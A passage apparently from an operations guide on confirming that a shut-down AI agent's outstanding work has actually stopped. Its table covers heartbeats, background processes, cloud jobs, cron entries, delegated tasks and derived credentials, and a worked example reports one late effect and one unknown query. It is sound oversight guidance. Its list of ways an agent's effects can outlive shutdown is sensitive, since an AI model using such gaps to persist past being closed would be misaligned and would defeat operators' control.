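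| Running activity with heartbeats | The worker's log shows that the function returned | The time from the formula above | The worker is silent, or its log has no end |
| Running activity without heartbeats | The function returned, or its process is gone and the receiving service has no unfinished request | The code's own time limit | The code has no limit and the worker is unreachable |
| Background process | Its control group is empty | Until the group empties; kill what remains | The machine is unreachable, or the process ran outside the group |
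| Cloud job | The provider reports a final status for its identifier | The job's own time limit or lease | The provider is unreachable, or a launch request may still be in transit |
| Queued message | The queue no longer has it, and the receiving program recorded the outcome | The message's expiry time, if the queue enforces one | The receiving program keeps no record |
| Schedule or cron entry | Someone has removed it, and every run it started has stopped | The longest time limit among those runs | There may be copies on machines nobody has checked |
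| Remote agent or tool task | The service reports a final status, including for work the task delegated | The service's own time limit | The task ID is lost, or the service only acknowledged the cancellation |
| Credential | Services reject it and any credentials derived from it | The longest time a service may cache it | Nobody knows what the agent derived from it |
| Step Functions Express execution | Five minutes have passed since it started, and any outside jobs have stopped | Five minutes from its start | There is no record of the jobs it launched |
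| Airflow task | The worker's log shows that the process ended | The next heartbeat, or about 150 seconds by default if the worker has lost contact | The worker's machine and logs are unavailable |

The operator uses a waiting time to decide when to look for evidence or escalate. If the evidence is still missing when the time is up, the item's status remains unknown.

Suppose the operator has closed the checkout agent and its three subagents, which had ten outstanding items. The three child workflows have closed, and the two timers have ended with their runs. Worker logs show that both log searches accepted cancellation and that the model call returned. They also show that the test server's restart finished 20 seconds after the operator closed the agent, which the server's own log confirms. The restart has stopped, but finishing after the agent closed makes it a late effect.

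The tenth item is the database query, whose worker no longer responds. The operator should report nine items as stopped, one of them with a late effect, and one as unknown, which makes the agent's overall status unknown. To find out whether the query has stopped, the operator can shut down the worker's machine, so that it can't send the query later, and then check the database for running queries and waiting requests. If the query is still running, the operator can end it there and check that the database has recorded its end.
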